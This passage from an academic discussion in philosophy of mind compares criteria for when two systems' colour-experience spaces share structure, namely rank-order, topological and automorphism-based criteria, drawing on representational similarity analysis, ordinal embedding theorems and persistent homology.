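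Even with transitivity, a strict partial order is weaker than a ranking by distance. Suppose the reference is white and the other chips are three greys, each slightly lighter than the last. Neighbouring greys may be too alike for the subject to see which is closer to white, while the darkest visibly differs more from white than the lightest does. A strict partial order permits this, but a ranking by distance does not, because if the first and second greys are equally far from white, and so are the second and third, then the first and third are too. Anyone who wants rank order to contain only what people experience must therefore treat some pairs as unranked instead of tied.

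The orders around different references must also be consistent with one another. Suppose that orange looks closer to red than purple does, that purple looks closer to orange than red does, and that red looks closer to purple than orange does. Each reference has a consistent order of its own. But if similarity is the same in both directions, the red–orange distance must be shorter than red–purple, which must be shorter than orange–purple, which must be shorter than red–orange, a contradiction. Kleiner and Ludwig use one reference throughout, so their argument does not exclude this case.

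### Comparisons with and without an anchor

Kleiner and Ludwig's comparisons are anchored, meaning that both pairs share a reference colour, as in whether A is closer to B than to C. Rank-order equivalence also covers comparisons between separate pairs, such as whether A is closer to B than C is to D. This four-place relation could pass their test too, if people experience one pair of colours as more alike than another. They seem to in clear cases, since two pale pinks look more alike than black and white do. It is much less plausible that everyone who looks at red and orange alongside blue and turquoise experiences one pair as more alike than the other.

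Some comparisons of separate pairs follow from anchored comparisons, which compare distances from a shared point. If B is closer to A than to C, and C is closer to B than to D, then A and B are closer together than C and D. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) uses four points on a line to show that not every comparison can be derived this way. In a slightly altered version of its example, two reds lie at 0 and 1 and two greens at 10 and 12. Moving the second green to 10.5 leaves every anchored comparison unchanged, but the greens, which were farther apart than the reds, are now closer together.

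| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| The two reds | 1 | 1 |
| The two greens | 2 | 0.5 |
| First red and first green | 10 | 10 |
| First red and second green | 12 | 10.5 |
| Second red and first green | 9 | 9 |
| Second red and second green | 11 | 9.5 |

For each of the four colours, the other three keep their order of similarity to it, so no anchored comparison changes. But the two reds used to be more alike than the two greens, and now they are less alike. A structuralist who counts only anchored comparisons has to say that the structure is the same. That is hard to accept if the subject can see which pair is more alike, so the choice between the two kinds of comparison depends on whether people experience one pair as more alike than the other.

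### Measuring agreement in rank

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) to neuroscience in 2008. The researcher lists the dissimilarity of every pair of stimuli in each system and correlates the two lists. With Spearman correlation, the dissimilarities first give way to their ranks. If there are *m* pairs and no ties, and *δ* is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two systems, the correlation is

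*ρ* = 1 − 6 · Σ*δ*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

In the example of the reds and greens, four of the six pairs move by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

Soares and colleagues measure agreement by counting comparisons instead. With *d* and *d′* for the distances in the two systems, as before, their triplet similarity index (TSI) and quadruplet similarity index (QSI) are

TSI = the share of triples (*i*, *j*, *k*) with sign(*d*(*i*, *j*) − *d*(*i*, *k*)) = sign(*d′*(*i*, *j*) − *d′*(*i*, *k*))

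QSI = the share of quadruples (*i*, *j*, *k*, *l*) with sign(*d*(*i*, *j*) − *d*(*k*, *l*)) = sign(*d′*(*i*, *j*) − *d′*(*k*, *l*))

The stimuli in each triple or quadruple are all different, and the sign is 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. TSI is therefore the probability that the systems agree on a random anchored comparison, and QSI is the probability that they agree on a random comparison of separate pairs. The reds and greens have a TSI of 1 but a QSI of 1/3.

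The two indices also show what a rank correlation measures. RSA can use Kendall's *τ* in place of Spearman's *ρ*, where *τ* is the share of comparisons on which the systems agree minus the share on which they disagree. For *N* stimuli without ties, Soares and colleagues' result amounts to

(*τ* + 1)/2 = (4 · TSI + (*N* − 3) · QSI) / (*N* + 1)

With 100 colours, anchored comparisons contribute about 4% of the weight and comparisons between separate pairs about 96%. If a researcher adopts rank-based RSA because people experience relative similarity, the score therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons that Kleiner and Ludwig's argument does not cover. Spearman correlation weights the comparisons differently but uses the same ranking of all pairs. TSI matches the argument better.

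Soares and colleagues prove that, without ties, TSI equals 1 exactly when the two systems give every stimulus the same *k* nearest neighbours, for every *k* from 1 to *N* − 2. Enlarging a colour's neighbourhood one colour at a time adds the other colours in order of closeness, so two systems whose neighbourhoods match at every size also have the same order. Matching at one size is a much weaker condition, because two systems can give every colour the same ten nearest neighbours but rank those ten, and all the colours farther away, differently.

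Two unrelated systems agree on about half of all comparisons, just as two coins match on half of all throws. Soares and colleagues show that this baseline depends on neither the number of stimuli nor the number of dimensions. In their simulations with unrelated random points, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and two refinements of canonical correlation analysis covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 as those numbers changed, and sometimes came close to a perfect score. Ties do matter. If a proportion *p* of the comparisons are ties in one system and *p′* in the other, the expected score for unrelated systems is

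*pp′* + ½(1 − *p*)(1 − *p′*)

Suppose people rate similarity on a coarse scale, so that one comparison in eight is a tie, while a network produces no ties. The chance baseline is then 0.44, and the network can score at most 0.875, because every human tie counts as a disagreement.

Collecting the data is also feasible. By Soares and colleagues' formula, about 18,400 randomly chosen comparisons are enough to estimate either index to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of stimuli. A large group of subjects could make that many comparisons.

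The indices are averages, so they can hide a difference that matters to a structuralist. Soares and colleagues prove limits on how much a few displaced points can change the score, and regard this as protection against outliers. By their formula, moving one colour out of 100 anywhere else changes at most 3% of the anchored comparisons and 4% of the others. A machine could therefore score 0.97 on TSI even if its scarlet were located among the greens.

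Requiring perfect agreement in rank order may be too strict, however. Soares and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of image-recognition network, on a standard set of small images and compared it with a copy trained from a different random starting point. The networks became more alike during training, but their rank orders never matched completely, so even these two networks have different structures under strict rank-order equivalence. A slight change in distance can reverse a close comparison, so two people with normal colour vision would probably fail the strict criterion too.

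### Why a dense ranking fixes the distances

For large samples in Euclidean space, sameness of rank order is almost as strict a criterion as sameness up to scale, even though it ignores the sizes of the distances. In *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014) proved a conjecture from the 1960s that the full ranking of distances among a large but finite set of points approximately determines their arrangement, apart from position, orientation, handedness and scale.

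Both Kleindessner and Luxburg's version of the theorem and Arias-Castro's require that the points fill a bounded, connected, open region ever more densely and that the two arrangements have the same number of dimensions. Kleindessner and Luxburg's proof also restricts the shape of the region (to a finite union of balls, for example) and uses comparisons of separate pairs, whereas Arias-Castro's needs only anchored comparisons, in which the two pairs share a point.

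Arias-Castro's proof is easiest to follow in a plane. Let *f* be a map that preserves anchored comparisons among densely packed points. Then *f* extends to a continuous map of the whole region. The rest of the proof has four steps.

1. If *x* is equally far from *y* and *z*, then *f*(*x*) is equally far from *f*(*y*) and *f*(*z*). To see this, push *z* slightly away from *x*. Now *y* is closer to *x*, so *f*(*y*) is no farther from *f*(*x*) than the image of the pushed point is. As the push shrinks to nothing, continuity gives the same result for *z* itself. Exchanging *y* and *z* gives the opposite inequality, so the distances are equal.
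2. It follows that *f* turns equilateral triangles into equilateral triangles. Any two nearby points *x* and *y* are opposite corners of a rhombus made of two such triangles with a common side. Unless *f* collapses the figure to a point, their images form a rhombus too. The midpoint of *x* and *y* is equally far from *x* and *y*, and equally far from the other two corners. Only the centre of the new rhombus has both properties, so *f* sends midpoints to midpoints.
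3. A continuous map that sends midpoints to midpoints is a linear map, apart from a shift.
4. A linear map that keeps equal lengths equal must stretch every direction by the same factor. So *f* can only rotate, reflect, shift and rescale.

The proof uses comparisons only within small neighbourhoods, which then join up across the region. If colour experience fills a Euclidean region, comparisons among very similar colours therefore determine how far red is from green, relative to every other distance, even if nobody ever compares red with green. They also determine how separate pairs compare. The reds and greens could have the same anchored comparisons but different rankings of separate pairs because there were no colours between them.

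Some kinds of comparison contain less information than others. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) considers judgments of which of three items is the most central. For a scale of greys, these judgments reveal only the order of the greys, not which end is black. Anchored comparisons of the same greys, if there are enough of them, also fix their relative spacing.

The theorem weakens the claim that the modeller adds the amounts. In a filled Euclidean region, the similarity comparisons determine the ratios between distances, and the modeller adds only the unit. Rank order and sameness up to scale therefore differ as criteria only if the colours are sparse or if at least one system's distances are those of neither a filled Euclidean region nor another space with midpoints.

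### How much freedom a small sample leaves

A short ranking of similarities determines little about the distances between colours. If, among three colours, A and B are the closest pair and A and C the farthest, the distances AB, BC and AC may be 1, 1.01 and 1.02, which form a nearly equilateral triangle, or 1, 100 and 100.5, which form a long, thin one.

A fourth colour does not help much, even if all the colours lie on a line. Suppose that A, B, C and D are greys from black to white, and that the pairs from closest to farthest are AB, BC, CD, AC, BD and AD. Both of these arrangements fit the ranking:

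| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | 0 | 30 | 63 | 100 |
| Second arrangement | 0 | 2 | 50.5 | 100 |

In the first arrangement, B is almost a third of the way from black to white, and in the second it is nearly black. People with these two grey scales would agree on every anchored and unanchored comparison among the four chips.

If the number of dimensions is also unknown, the ranking restricts the arrangement of points even less. According to *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019), any ranking of the distances between *n* points fits some arrangement of them in *n* − 2 dimensions. One way to construct such an arrangement is to add a suitable constant to the square of every distance, which preserves the ranking and makes the distances fit a Euclidean space. A network with 4,096 dimensions could therefore rank the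 similarities between 100 colours in any order. A network that ranks them as people do is informative, but the ranking alone cannot show that its colour space has three dimensions.

The freedom that a rank order of similarities leaves in placing items shrinks as the sample grows, and for hues one can calculate how fast. Suppose a researcher knows the positions of 20 evenly spaced hues on a ring and asks where a new hue belongs. Each comparison, such as whether the new hue is closer to red or to yellow, shows on which side of the line midway between those two the new hue lies. These lines cut the ring into 40 arcs of 9 degrees, and a complete set of answers places the new hue in one of them. With 200 known hues, the arcs are 0.9 degrees long.

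The known hues also have to cover enough of the ring. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) proves that any hue can be located exactly in the limit if the known hues densely fill half of the ring, and gives a counterexample for a shorter arc. For example, if the known hues run only from 0 to 140 degrees, their order of similarity is the same for every new hue between 320 and 360 degrees, starting with the known hue at 0 degrees. The researcher cannot use the comparisons to distinguish these new hues, however many known hues are added inside the arc. On the surface of a sphere, by contrast, any filled patch of known points is enough.

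For filled regions, Arias-Castro proves that the largest error in the reconstruction is at most proportional to the largest gap in the sample if the ranking includes separate pairs. In three dimensions, halving this bound takes about eight times as many colours. With anchored comparisons alone, Arias-Castro proves only a bound proportional to the square root of the gap, and halving that bound takes about 64 times as many colours.

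### Dense samples with the same ranking

The ring of hues showed that a dense sample does not help if one of the spaces is curved. One of the two sets of distances in that example was not Euclidean, but the problem also arises when both are Euclidean. Suppose a complete scale of greys lies along a straight line in one system and along a half circle in another, with the distance between two greys measured in a straight line in both. The systems rank all pairs identically, but the proportions between distances differ, as they did on the ring. The theorem does not apply because the half circle needs two dimensions and the line only one.

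The same thing can happen with the whole colour space. If the distances *d* among 100 colours fit in three dimensions, then the distances √(1 − *e*^(−*d*²)) always fit in 99 dimensions and have the same ranking. Distances of 1 and 2 become about 0.80 and 0.99, so their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.25. A network with thousands of dimensions could hold this arrangement. Its ranking would match people's on every comparison, so it would have the human colour structure by rank order but not up to scale. To infer that the proportions match, a researcher would also have to show that the network's colours fill a flat three-dimensional region.

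A ranking of similarities can fix the distances even in a space that is not flat everywhere. Le Gouic remarks that the space need only contain two points joined by a shortest path about as long as the greatest distance in the space. Suppose that black and white are the two most different colours, and that the greys between them form such a path. Repeated halving divides the path into equal steps, and comparing any other pair of colours with stretches of the path gives their distance in those steps. If both systems have such a scale of greys and rank all pairs of colours in the same order, their distances are the same up to a common factor, whatever the shape of the rest of the space.

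The scale of greys works as a ruler only if people can compare a difference in hue with a difference in lightness, and these are usually differences between pairs with no colour in common. If experience contains only anchored comparisons, in which the two pairs share a colour, the scale cannot be used as a ruler. Le Gouic's guarantee for finite samples also requires a great many colours. It keeps the error below the greatest distance between colours only if every colour in the space is within about 0.2% of that distance from a sampled colour. A scale of greys would need about 250 samples, and a ball-shaped colour space more than 15 million. The guarantee covers the worst case, so reconstructions from smaller samples may be much better than it implies.

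## Topological equivalence

On a colour wheel, orange shades into yellow and yellow into green. People can see this without judging how much any two colours differ, or even which of two differences is larger. The case for topological equivalence is that facts of this kind are more clearly part of experience than distances or rankings are. These facts include which qualities shade into which, whether a series of qualities closes into a ring, and whether there are gaps that no gradual change can cross.

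People whose colour spaces differ in the distances between colours may still share the same topology. Ann and Bob distinguish very different numbers of hues, and one of them may have a wider range of greens, but for both of them the hues form a closed ring. If topological equivalence is the criterion for sameness of structure, these differences do not change what any colour looks like.

Some subjects' experiences still differ in structure by this criterion. At a fixed lightness, the colours of a normally sighted person fill a disc, with grey in the middle and the most saturated hues around the edge. On the standard account, the colours of someone who lacks the red- or green-sensitive cones of the retina lie along a line from blue through grey to yellow. Removing grey cuts the line in two but leaves the disc in one piece, so the line and the disc are not topologically equivalent. Under this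 criterion, then, ordinary variation in colour vision makes no difference to structure but this form of colour blindness does, which is roughly how people talk about colour vision.

Gaps matter for telling the senses apart. One can pass gradually from red to yellow, but not from red to the sound of middle C. Rosenthal claims that no stimulus for one sense is ever just noticeably different from a stimulus for another, which in effect means that colours and sounds form separate pieces.

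*Perceptual spaces and their symmetries* (2020) cautions that an intuitive notion of similarity does not guarantee that the items compared form a space with a topology, let alone distances. A structuralist therefore needs an argument from experience to a topology, and the best-developed attempts start from the unity of consciousness.

### Topology from the unity of experience

Prentner (2019), in *Consciousness and topologically structured phenomenal spaces*, combines topology with mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, to model how the objects in someone's experience make up a whole. As Kleiner and Ludwig describe it, the construction starts from a relation of overlap between mental objects and yields only a pre-topology, which is a weaker structure than a topology.

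The weakness arises because overlap is not transitive. In a topology, closing a set adds whatever touches it, and closing it again adds nothing more. Suppose A overlaps B and B overlaps C, but A does not overlap C. If closing a set means adding everything that overlaps one of its members, closing {A} gives {A, B}, and closing that gives {A, B, C}. Repeating the step until it adds nothing would produce a topology, but it would show only which items are connected by a chain of overlaps. The same problem would arise for colours if "overlap" meant "looks the same". In a long series of greys from black to white, each may look the same as the next, so any closed set that contained black would also contain white.

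Kleiner and Ludwig arrive at a topology differently, using a thesis about unity from Bayne and Chalmers. The thesis says that whenever a subject has a set of phenomenal states at one time, a further state subsumes them all. This state is what it is like to have them together. Kleiner and Ludwig treat it as an aspect of experience and apply their test. A variation removes the experience of the set as unified if it removes one of the states or replaces it with a state outside the set, but not if it keeps all the states within the set. The set therefore passes the test.

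Taken literally, the thesis leads to a regress, because each unifying state forms new sets with the states it unifies, and each new set needs its own unifying state. Kleiner and Ludwig avoid this by applying the thesis only to sets that the subject experiences as unified. Their example is the regions of the visual field, where a region is a set of positions. They find that these regions seem to satisfy the axioms for closed sets. The whole field is a region, any intersection of regions is a region, and the union of any two regions is a region. They add the empty set freely because it needs no corresponding experience.

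Some of these steps are open to doubt. A patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right may not form a region that anyone experiences as unified. If two regions touch at only one point, their intersection is that point, which may be too small to experience. Kleiner and Ludwig acknowledge that visual experience may contain regions but no positions. The axioms also do not determine which topology the visual field has. A field whose only regions were its left half, its right half, the whole and the empty set would also satisfy them.

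Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns the layout of a single experience, not the similarity of qualities. A scarlet patch may lie next to a green one in the visual field, though scarlet and green are far apart in colour space. A photographic negative has the same regions as the original scene but different colours, so the topology of regions cannot determine what the colours look like. The same limit applies to Haun and Tononi's account of spatial experience, which *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness* (2024) describes using the night sky as an example of an extended canvas. Spots on the canvas may overlap, fuse or include one another, which corresponds to the intersection, union and inclusion of sets. If the spots are open sets, they form a topology of where things appear.

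The argument from unity does not extend easily to colours. People rarely see all the colours at once, and the unity thesis covers only states that occur together. People do see all the hues at once on a colour wheel, but red and green are then as unified as red and orange, so unity cannot be used to tell which hues are neighbours. Gradual change is a better candidate, since people can see a sunset fade from one colour into another. A structuralist would still have to show that the experience of fading changes exactly when the proposed topology does.

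### Estimating topology from a sample

Topological equivalence is uninformative for finite samples, so researchers build a shape from the sampled points and count its connected pieces, its loops, such as the one in a circle, and its hollows, such as the inside of a sphere. *Topological consistency via kernel estimation* (2014) explains the theory behind these counts, called homology. Topologically equivalent spaces always have the same counts, but so do some spaces that are not equivalent. A disc and a line each have one piece and no loops, so the counts do not distinguish the two kinds of colour vision described above. Only the most saturated hues form the ring, so a researcher who samples the whole colour space will not find it.

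The usual method is persistent homology. Like the Geometry Score, it links points that lie within a threshold distance of each other and gradually raises that threshold. It fills in every triangle whose corners are all linked, and records the thresholds at which each loop appears and is filled in. A loop that stays open over a wide range of thresholds probably reflects the shape of the underlying space. Suppose a system's states for 12 hues lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are 0.52 apart, so a loop appears at that threshold. The loop is filled in at 1.73, when hues a third of the way round become linked and a triangle spans the circle. The table shows what happens if the researcher leaves out neighbouring purples.

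| Purples left out | Loop appears at | Loop fills in at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| One | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Two | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Three | Never | – |

Human data show the same effect. *The ecological collapse of color* (2026) applies persistent homology to two classic datasets. For Ekman's 1954 similarity data on 14 spectral hues, which include no purples, the score for a ring is 0.13, and the hues form an open horseshoe with red and violet far apart at its ends. For the Munsell colours, which include purples, the score is 3.12 and the ring closes. The preprint presents this as a check on its method, since the circularity of hue was already well known.

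Like the Geometry Score, persistent homology depends on distances, so it can miss an existing ring. Suppose Ann's 12 hues lie evenly around a circle. Bob's ring is also complete, but one step between neighbouring chips takes up 150 of its 360 degrees, and the other 11 steps share the rest equally. The two rings are topologically equivalent, but the calculation finds a loop only for Ann, because the threshold that links the two sides of Bob's wide step also fills in his loop. More chips within the wide step would reveal the loop, but the researcher would first have to suspect that they were needed.

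The order in which the links form depends only on the ranking of the distances. Two systems that rank all pairs by distance in the same order therefore produce the same loops in the same order, and the sizes of the distances affect only how long each loop lasts. In finite samples, the estimated topology summarizes the ranking and contains less information than the ranking.

*Categorical AI phenomenology* (Prentner, 2026) extends the topological approach to artificial systems. Its toy model reduces 50 artificially generated points from five features to three dimensions, then links pairs whose cosine similarity, a measure based on the angle between their vectors, reaches a chosen threshold. The largest fully linked groups contain an average of 2.27 points at a threshold of 0.98 and 3.97 at 0.74. Prentner suggests that separate pieces have merged into a unified structure when only one connected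 piece remains.

Merging into one piece is by itself a weak sign of unity, because any finite set of points does so once the threshold is loose enough. Systems can differ in how loose the threshold has to be, which is a fact about degrees of similarity. The choice of cosine similarity also matters, since it ignores the lengths of the vectors. Prentner offers the model only as an illustration, and its random-looking data do not come from any system that might be conscious.

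### Topology against geometry in brains and networks

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, tested whether topology is enough to recognise what a brain area does. Their topological variant of representational similarity analysis (RSA) replaces each distance *d* with a value between 0 and 1, using a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*:

- 0, if *d* ≤ *l*
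- (*d* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*), if *l* < *d* < *u*
- 1, if *d* ≥ *u*

Pairs of stimuli whose distance is below the lower threshold, *l*, are treated as being in the same place, and pairs whose distance is above the upper threshold, *u*, are treated as maximally different. If *l* is zero and *u* is the largest distance, the method preserves all the proportions between distances, as ordinary representational similarity analysis (RSA) does. If *l* and *u* are nearly equal, it preserves little except which stimuli are neighbours.

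Lin and Kriegeskorte discard differences among large distances because, they argue, a system that can already tell two stimuli apart perfectly gains nothing by moving them farther apart. They compare a representational space to a storage room, where related things need to be together but unrelated things can go almost anywhere else. They also discard differences among the smallest distances, because these are the most vulnerable to noise.

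Researchers used brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places, and examined eight visual regions. They tried to identify each region in one person by finding its closest match among the averages of the eight regions in the other 23. Settings that emphasised topology identified regions about as well as settings that preserved more of the geometry (*p* = 0.43 for the difference). Settings that registered only whether two images were very close neighbours did worse than both (*p* ≈ 0.005 in each case).

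The best result came from *l* = 0.40 and *u* = 0.65. Because Lin and Kriegeskorte first converted the distances to ranks, this setting treats the closest 40% of pairs as identical and the farthest 35% as equally different, and keeps gradations only for the 25% in between. But other settings did about as well, and this one did not significantly improve on the full ranked distances.

A second test involved identifying which layer a set of states came from, using ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier trained from different starting points. Topological and geometric settings again performed similarly when the distances contained little noise, but the geometric ones did better with more noise. Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topology captures most of what distinguishes the regions and layers, but should not generally replace geometry.

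The result is of limited use to a structuralist. Failing to find a difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good. The topological settings are also not strictly topological, since a continuous map can move pairs across a threshold. And what is enough to identify a brain region may not be enough to capture phenomenal character. For example, most people can tell red from orange and red from green without error, but red and green look more different. Compressing large distances can discard this kind of information.

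Lin and Kriegeskorte do identify a task for which topology is the right tool. Some theories predict only the topology of a set of neural states, and many different sets of distances would fit that prediction. In one demonstration, 40 imaginary stimuli lie along a figure of eight that either crosses itself or narrowly misses doing so, and that is either flat or bent. Ordinary distances group the figures by whether they are flat or bent, while distances measured along the figure group them by whether they have two holes (those that cross) or one (those that do not).

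### Isolated points and stretched scales

Finite sets are topologically equivalent if they have the same number of members, which gives odd results if a subject has finitely many qualities. If Ann has exactly 20 hue qualities and Carol has exactly 20 smells, Ann's hues and Carol's smells have the same structure by this criterion. A structuralist who holds that structure fixes character would have to conclude that seeing Ann's hues is like smelling Carol's smells.

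The structuralist can reply that colour experience is continuous, but gradual shading is weak evidence for that. A computer screen can show what looks like a smooth transition from black to white using only a few hundred greys. If experience itself had very fine steps, it might seem just as smooth to the subject. Under topological equivalence, a continuum and a finely stepped series are no more alike than any infinite set and any finite set, even though no one may be able to tell them apart by introspection.

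Continuous spaces face the opposite difficulty, because a continuous map can stretch a tiny difference into a huge one. Put Ann's greys on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let Dan's greys follow this rule:

| Ann's greys | Dan's greys for the same chips |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

The map is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, so by this criterion Ann and Dan have the same structure, even when the comparison pairs each chip with itself. But two chips at 0.50 and 0.51, which Ann can hardly tell apart, look almost black and almost white to Dan. Most of the greys that Ann sees as clearly different look nearly the same to him. Any structuralist who starts from the idea that similarity determines what experiences are like has reason to reject a criterion on which Ann and Dan have the same structure.

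Less extreme stretching occurs in real perception. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of striped patterns at every orientation. Rotating the stripes by 180 degrees restores the original pattern, so the neural states should form a ring. The brain may represent vertical and horizontal stripes more precisely than slanted ones, because they are more common in natural scenes. A ring with this bias is topologically equivalent to one with evenly spaced orientations, so the criterion misses an important feature of the neural code.

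### Topology as a necessary condition

A defender of topological equivalence can concede all this and treat it as one necessary condition among several. For continuous spaces without a smallest distance, each of the other four criteria already implies it, so adding it to any of them makes no difference, but it can still serve as a quick test. If a system's states for the saturated hues form an open strip and the human ones form a ring, the structures differ and there is no need to compare distances. Brouwer and Heeger found a loop in V4 but not in V1, which is a better reason to doubt that V1 has the right structure than to conclude that V4 does.

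Failing the test of topological equivalence may matter less than it appears to. Suppose someone has normal colour vision but cannot experience one narrow band of purples. The missing band turns the ring of hues into a strip, so the person's hues are no longer topologically equivalent to anyone else's. Yet all the relations among the remaining hues are unchanged, and it would be odd to conclude that yellow must look very different to this person. The topological test shows only that the ring is open, whereas a graded measure of distances would show that the departure from normal is small.

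A structuralist who holds that topological equivalence is necessary for sameness of structure also has to say what else is required. If the further condition is sameness of ranking or proportion, the topological condition adds almost nothing. A condition that keeps part of the information in the distances would be more interesting.

### Neighbourhoods and local distances

One intermediate criterion requires two systems to have the same neighbours, so that colours close together for one subject are also close together for the other. Researchers often score AI models by a similar criterion. Unlike topological equivalence, this criterion is informative for finite sets. If each of Ann's 20 hues is linked to the hues on either side, the links form a ring, while Carol's smells might form a few separate clusters. Dan's greys also fail the test, because the chips at 0.50 and 0.51 are neighbours for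 Ann but not for him.

The criterion needs a rule for what counts as a neighbour. Defining neighbours as everything within a fixed distance requires a unit of distance. Using a fixed number of nearest neighbours avoids this problem, but nothing in experience seems to favour five neighbours over ten. Soares and colleagues' theorem implies that requiring agreement for every number of neighbours is equivalent to requiring agreement on all anchored comparisons. Lin and Kriegeskorte's results also count against using only the closest neighbours, at least for identifying brain regions.

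Another option is to keep only the distances between close neighbours and measure longer ones by adding up the small steps along the shortest path through the colours in between. Rosenthal's count of just noticeable differences (JNDs) is a version of this, with every small step equal to one. A defender can argue that people judge small differences more reliably than large ones, and Rosenthal's doubts about whether red is more like turquoise or forest green support this argument. The criterion ignores bending, so a scale of greys along a half circle matches one along a straight line if their small steps are proportional, even though the direct distances between their ends are not in the same proportion.

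In a flat region without gaps or dents, the shortest path between two points is a straight line, so the small distances determine all the others, and the criterion of preserving small distances is as strict as preserving every distance. Elsewhere, the criterion assumes that large differences have no felt size beyond the sum of the steps between them. That assumption could be false, since black and white may look less different than the sum of the small steps between them would suggest.

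Path lengths also depend heavily on which stimuli the researcher includes, as Lin and Kriegeskorte point out. In the example of 12 evenly spaced hues with links only between neighbours, suppose a violet is three steps from red by way of two purples. If the experiment leaves out those purples, the shortest path has nine steps, through blue, green and yellow. A holist would consider that result correct for a subject who could not experience purple at all, but for a subject who can, it is an error caused by the choice of chips.

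## Whether the criterion gives each quality its own place

If relations fix what red is like, then red must stand in relations that no other colour does. Otherwise two colours that look different would share all their relations, and the relations could not explain why they look different. The criterion of sameness specifies which relations count, so it affects whether each colour has its own place, and the five criteria differ in this respect.

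### Structuralism as a lack of symmetry

Kleiner states this requirement mathematically. An automorphism is a one-to-one mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves its relations. Turning a square by 90 degrees is an example. The identity, which leaves every point where it is, is always an automorphism. If it is the only one, no points can change places without disturbing some relation, so every point has a unique location. Kleiner concludes that structuralism about a domain, such as the colour qualities, is true if and only if the domain's only automorphism is the identity.

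Most spaces in mathematics and physics fail this condition. A flat plane, for instance, can be rotated or reflected without changing any distance. Kleiner therefore distinguishes structural approaches, which describe experience with mathematical spaces, from structuralist ones, which claim that location in the space is enough to single out each experience. Chalmers's weak methodological structuralism is only structural, so symmetries are not a problem for it. They are a problem for anyone who claims that relations are enough to identify red, and a worse problem for anyone who claims that red consists in those relations. Similarity judgments, for example, would fail to detect an inverted spectrum only if the inversion were an automorphism other than the identity.

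A structuralist could make the weaker claim that relations fix the whole pattern, including how many positions it has, but not which quality occupies which position. This view is coherent, but it gives up the claim that relations fix what red is like.

### Counting automorphisms

Under a given criterion, an automorphism is a permitted transformation that carries a structure onto itself. If a looser criterion permits everything that a stricter one does, it keeps all the stricter criterion's automorphisms and may add more. Loosening a criterion can therefore take away a quality's unique place but never create one. This applies when moving from exact isometry to sameness up to scale, and from there to either linear or rank-order equivalence. It does not apply between linear and rank-order equivalence, because each permits changes that the other forbids.

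The rectangle with corners A (0, 0), B (3, 0), C (0, 4) and D (3, 4) shows the effect. The table gives the number of automorphisms before and after D moves to (4, 5).

| Criterion | Rectangle | With D at (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact isometry | 4 | 1 |
| Sameness up to scale | 4 | 1 |
| Rank-order equivalence | 4 | 1 |
| Linear equivalence | 8 | 1 |
| Topological equivalence | 24 | 24 |

The rectangle's four distance-preserving automorphisms are the identity, a left–right flip, a top–bottom flip and both flips together. Allowing a change of scale adds none, because the longest distance must go to the longest distance, so the scale factor must be 1. Requiring only that the ranking of distances be preserved adds none either, because the closest pairs must go to the closest pairs, the next closest to the next closest, and so on, so every distance stays the same. The same reasoning applies to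 any finite set of qualities, so for such sets the automorphism condition gives no reason to choose one of these three criteria over another.

Linear equivalence allows eight automorphisms because a linear map can stretch the rectangle into a square, which has eight symmetries. Under topological equivalence, the four corners are just isolated points, which can be rearranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

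After D moves, the six distances are 3, 4, 4.12, 5, 5.10 and 6.40. They are all different, so a mapping that preserves the distances or their order must map each pair to itself, and therefore each point to itself. A linear map must also leave every point in place. The step from A to D equals 4/3 of the step from A to B plus 5/4 of the step from A to C. A linear map preserves this relation, and no other assignment of the four letters satisfies it. There are still 24 mappings that preserve the topology, because moving an isolated point doesn't change the topology.

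Kleiner's earlier *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) puts two experiences in the same class if some automorphism maps one to the other. The structure alone can specify an experience only up to its class. All four corners of the rectangle belong to one class, so the relations identify a state only as one of the corners. With D at (4, 5), each state has its own class under every criterion except topological equivalence.

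A structuralist can also break a symmetry by enlarging the domain. Adding a fifth state at (1, 0) to the original rectangle reduces the count to 1 under the first four criteria, because the new state is at a different distance from each corner. Under topological equivalence, however, the fifth state raises the count from 24 to 120. Colours might also gain unique places in a larger domain. Kleiner suggests that including valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a colour is) and other felt attributes could remove symmetries that remain in colour space.

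Researchers sometimes appeal to the Yoneda lemma of category theory to show that relations characterise each quality. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in the Qualia Structure research programme, which studies experiences through their relations. According to the lemma, an object's relations to all the objects in its category characterise it up to isomorphism. But using the lemma to compare two objects means holding the others fixed. In the rectangle, A is 4 from C and B is 5 from C, which distinguishes A from B if one already knows which corner is C. The automorphism condition is more demanding because it requires the corners to be distinguishable when none has been identified beforehand.

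### Discs, rings and irregular solids

Topological equivalence does no better with continuous spaces. Let the disc of colours at a fixed lightness have radius 1, with grey at its centre, and let *p* be any point inside it, such as a dull orange. Every point of the disc can be written as *ru*, where *u* is a point on the edge and *r* is a number from 0 to 1. The map

*f*(*ru*) = (1 − *r*)*p* + *ru*

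leaves the edge alone and moves grey to *p*. It replaces each spoke from the centre to the edge with a spoke from *p* to the same point on the edge, and it is one-to-one and continuous in both directions. By combining one such map with the reverse of another, one can carry any interior colour to any other.

The disc therefore has only two classes of colour under topological equivalence, those inside and those on the edge. If all the colours together fill a solid ball, there are again two classes. Scarlet, white and black all lie on the surface, so the relations that topology preserves do not distinguish scarlet from the other two.

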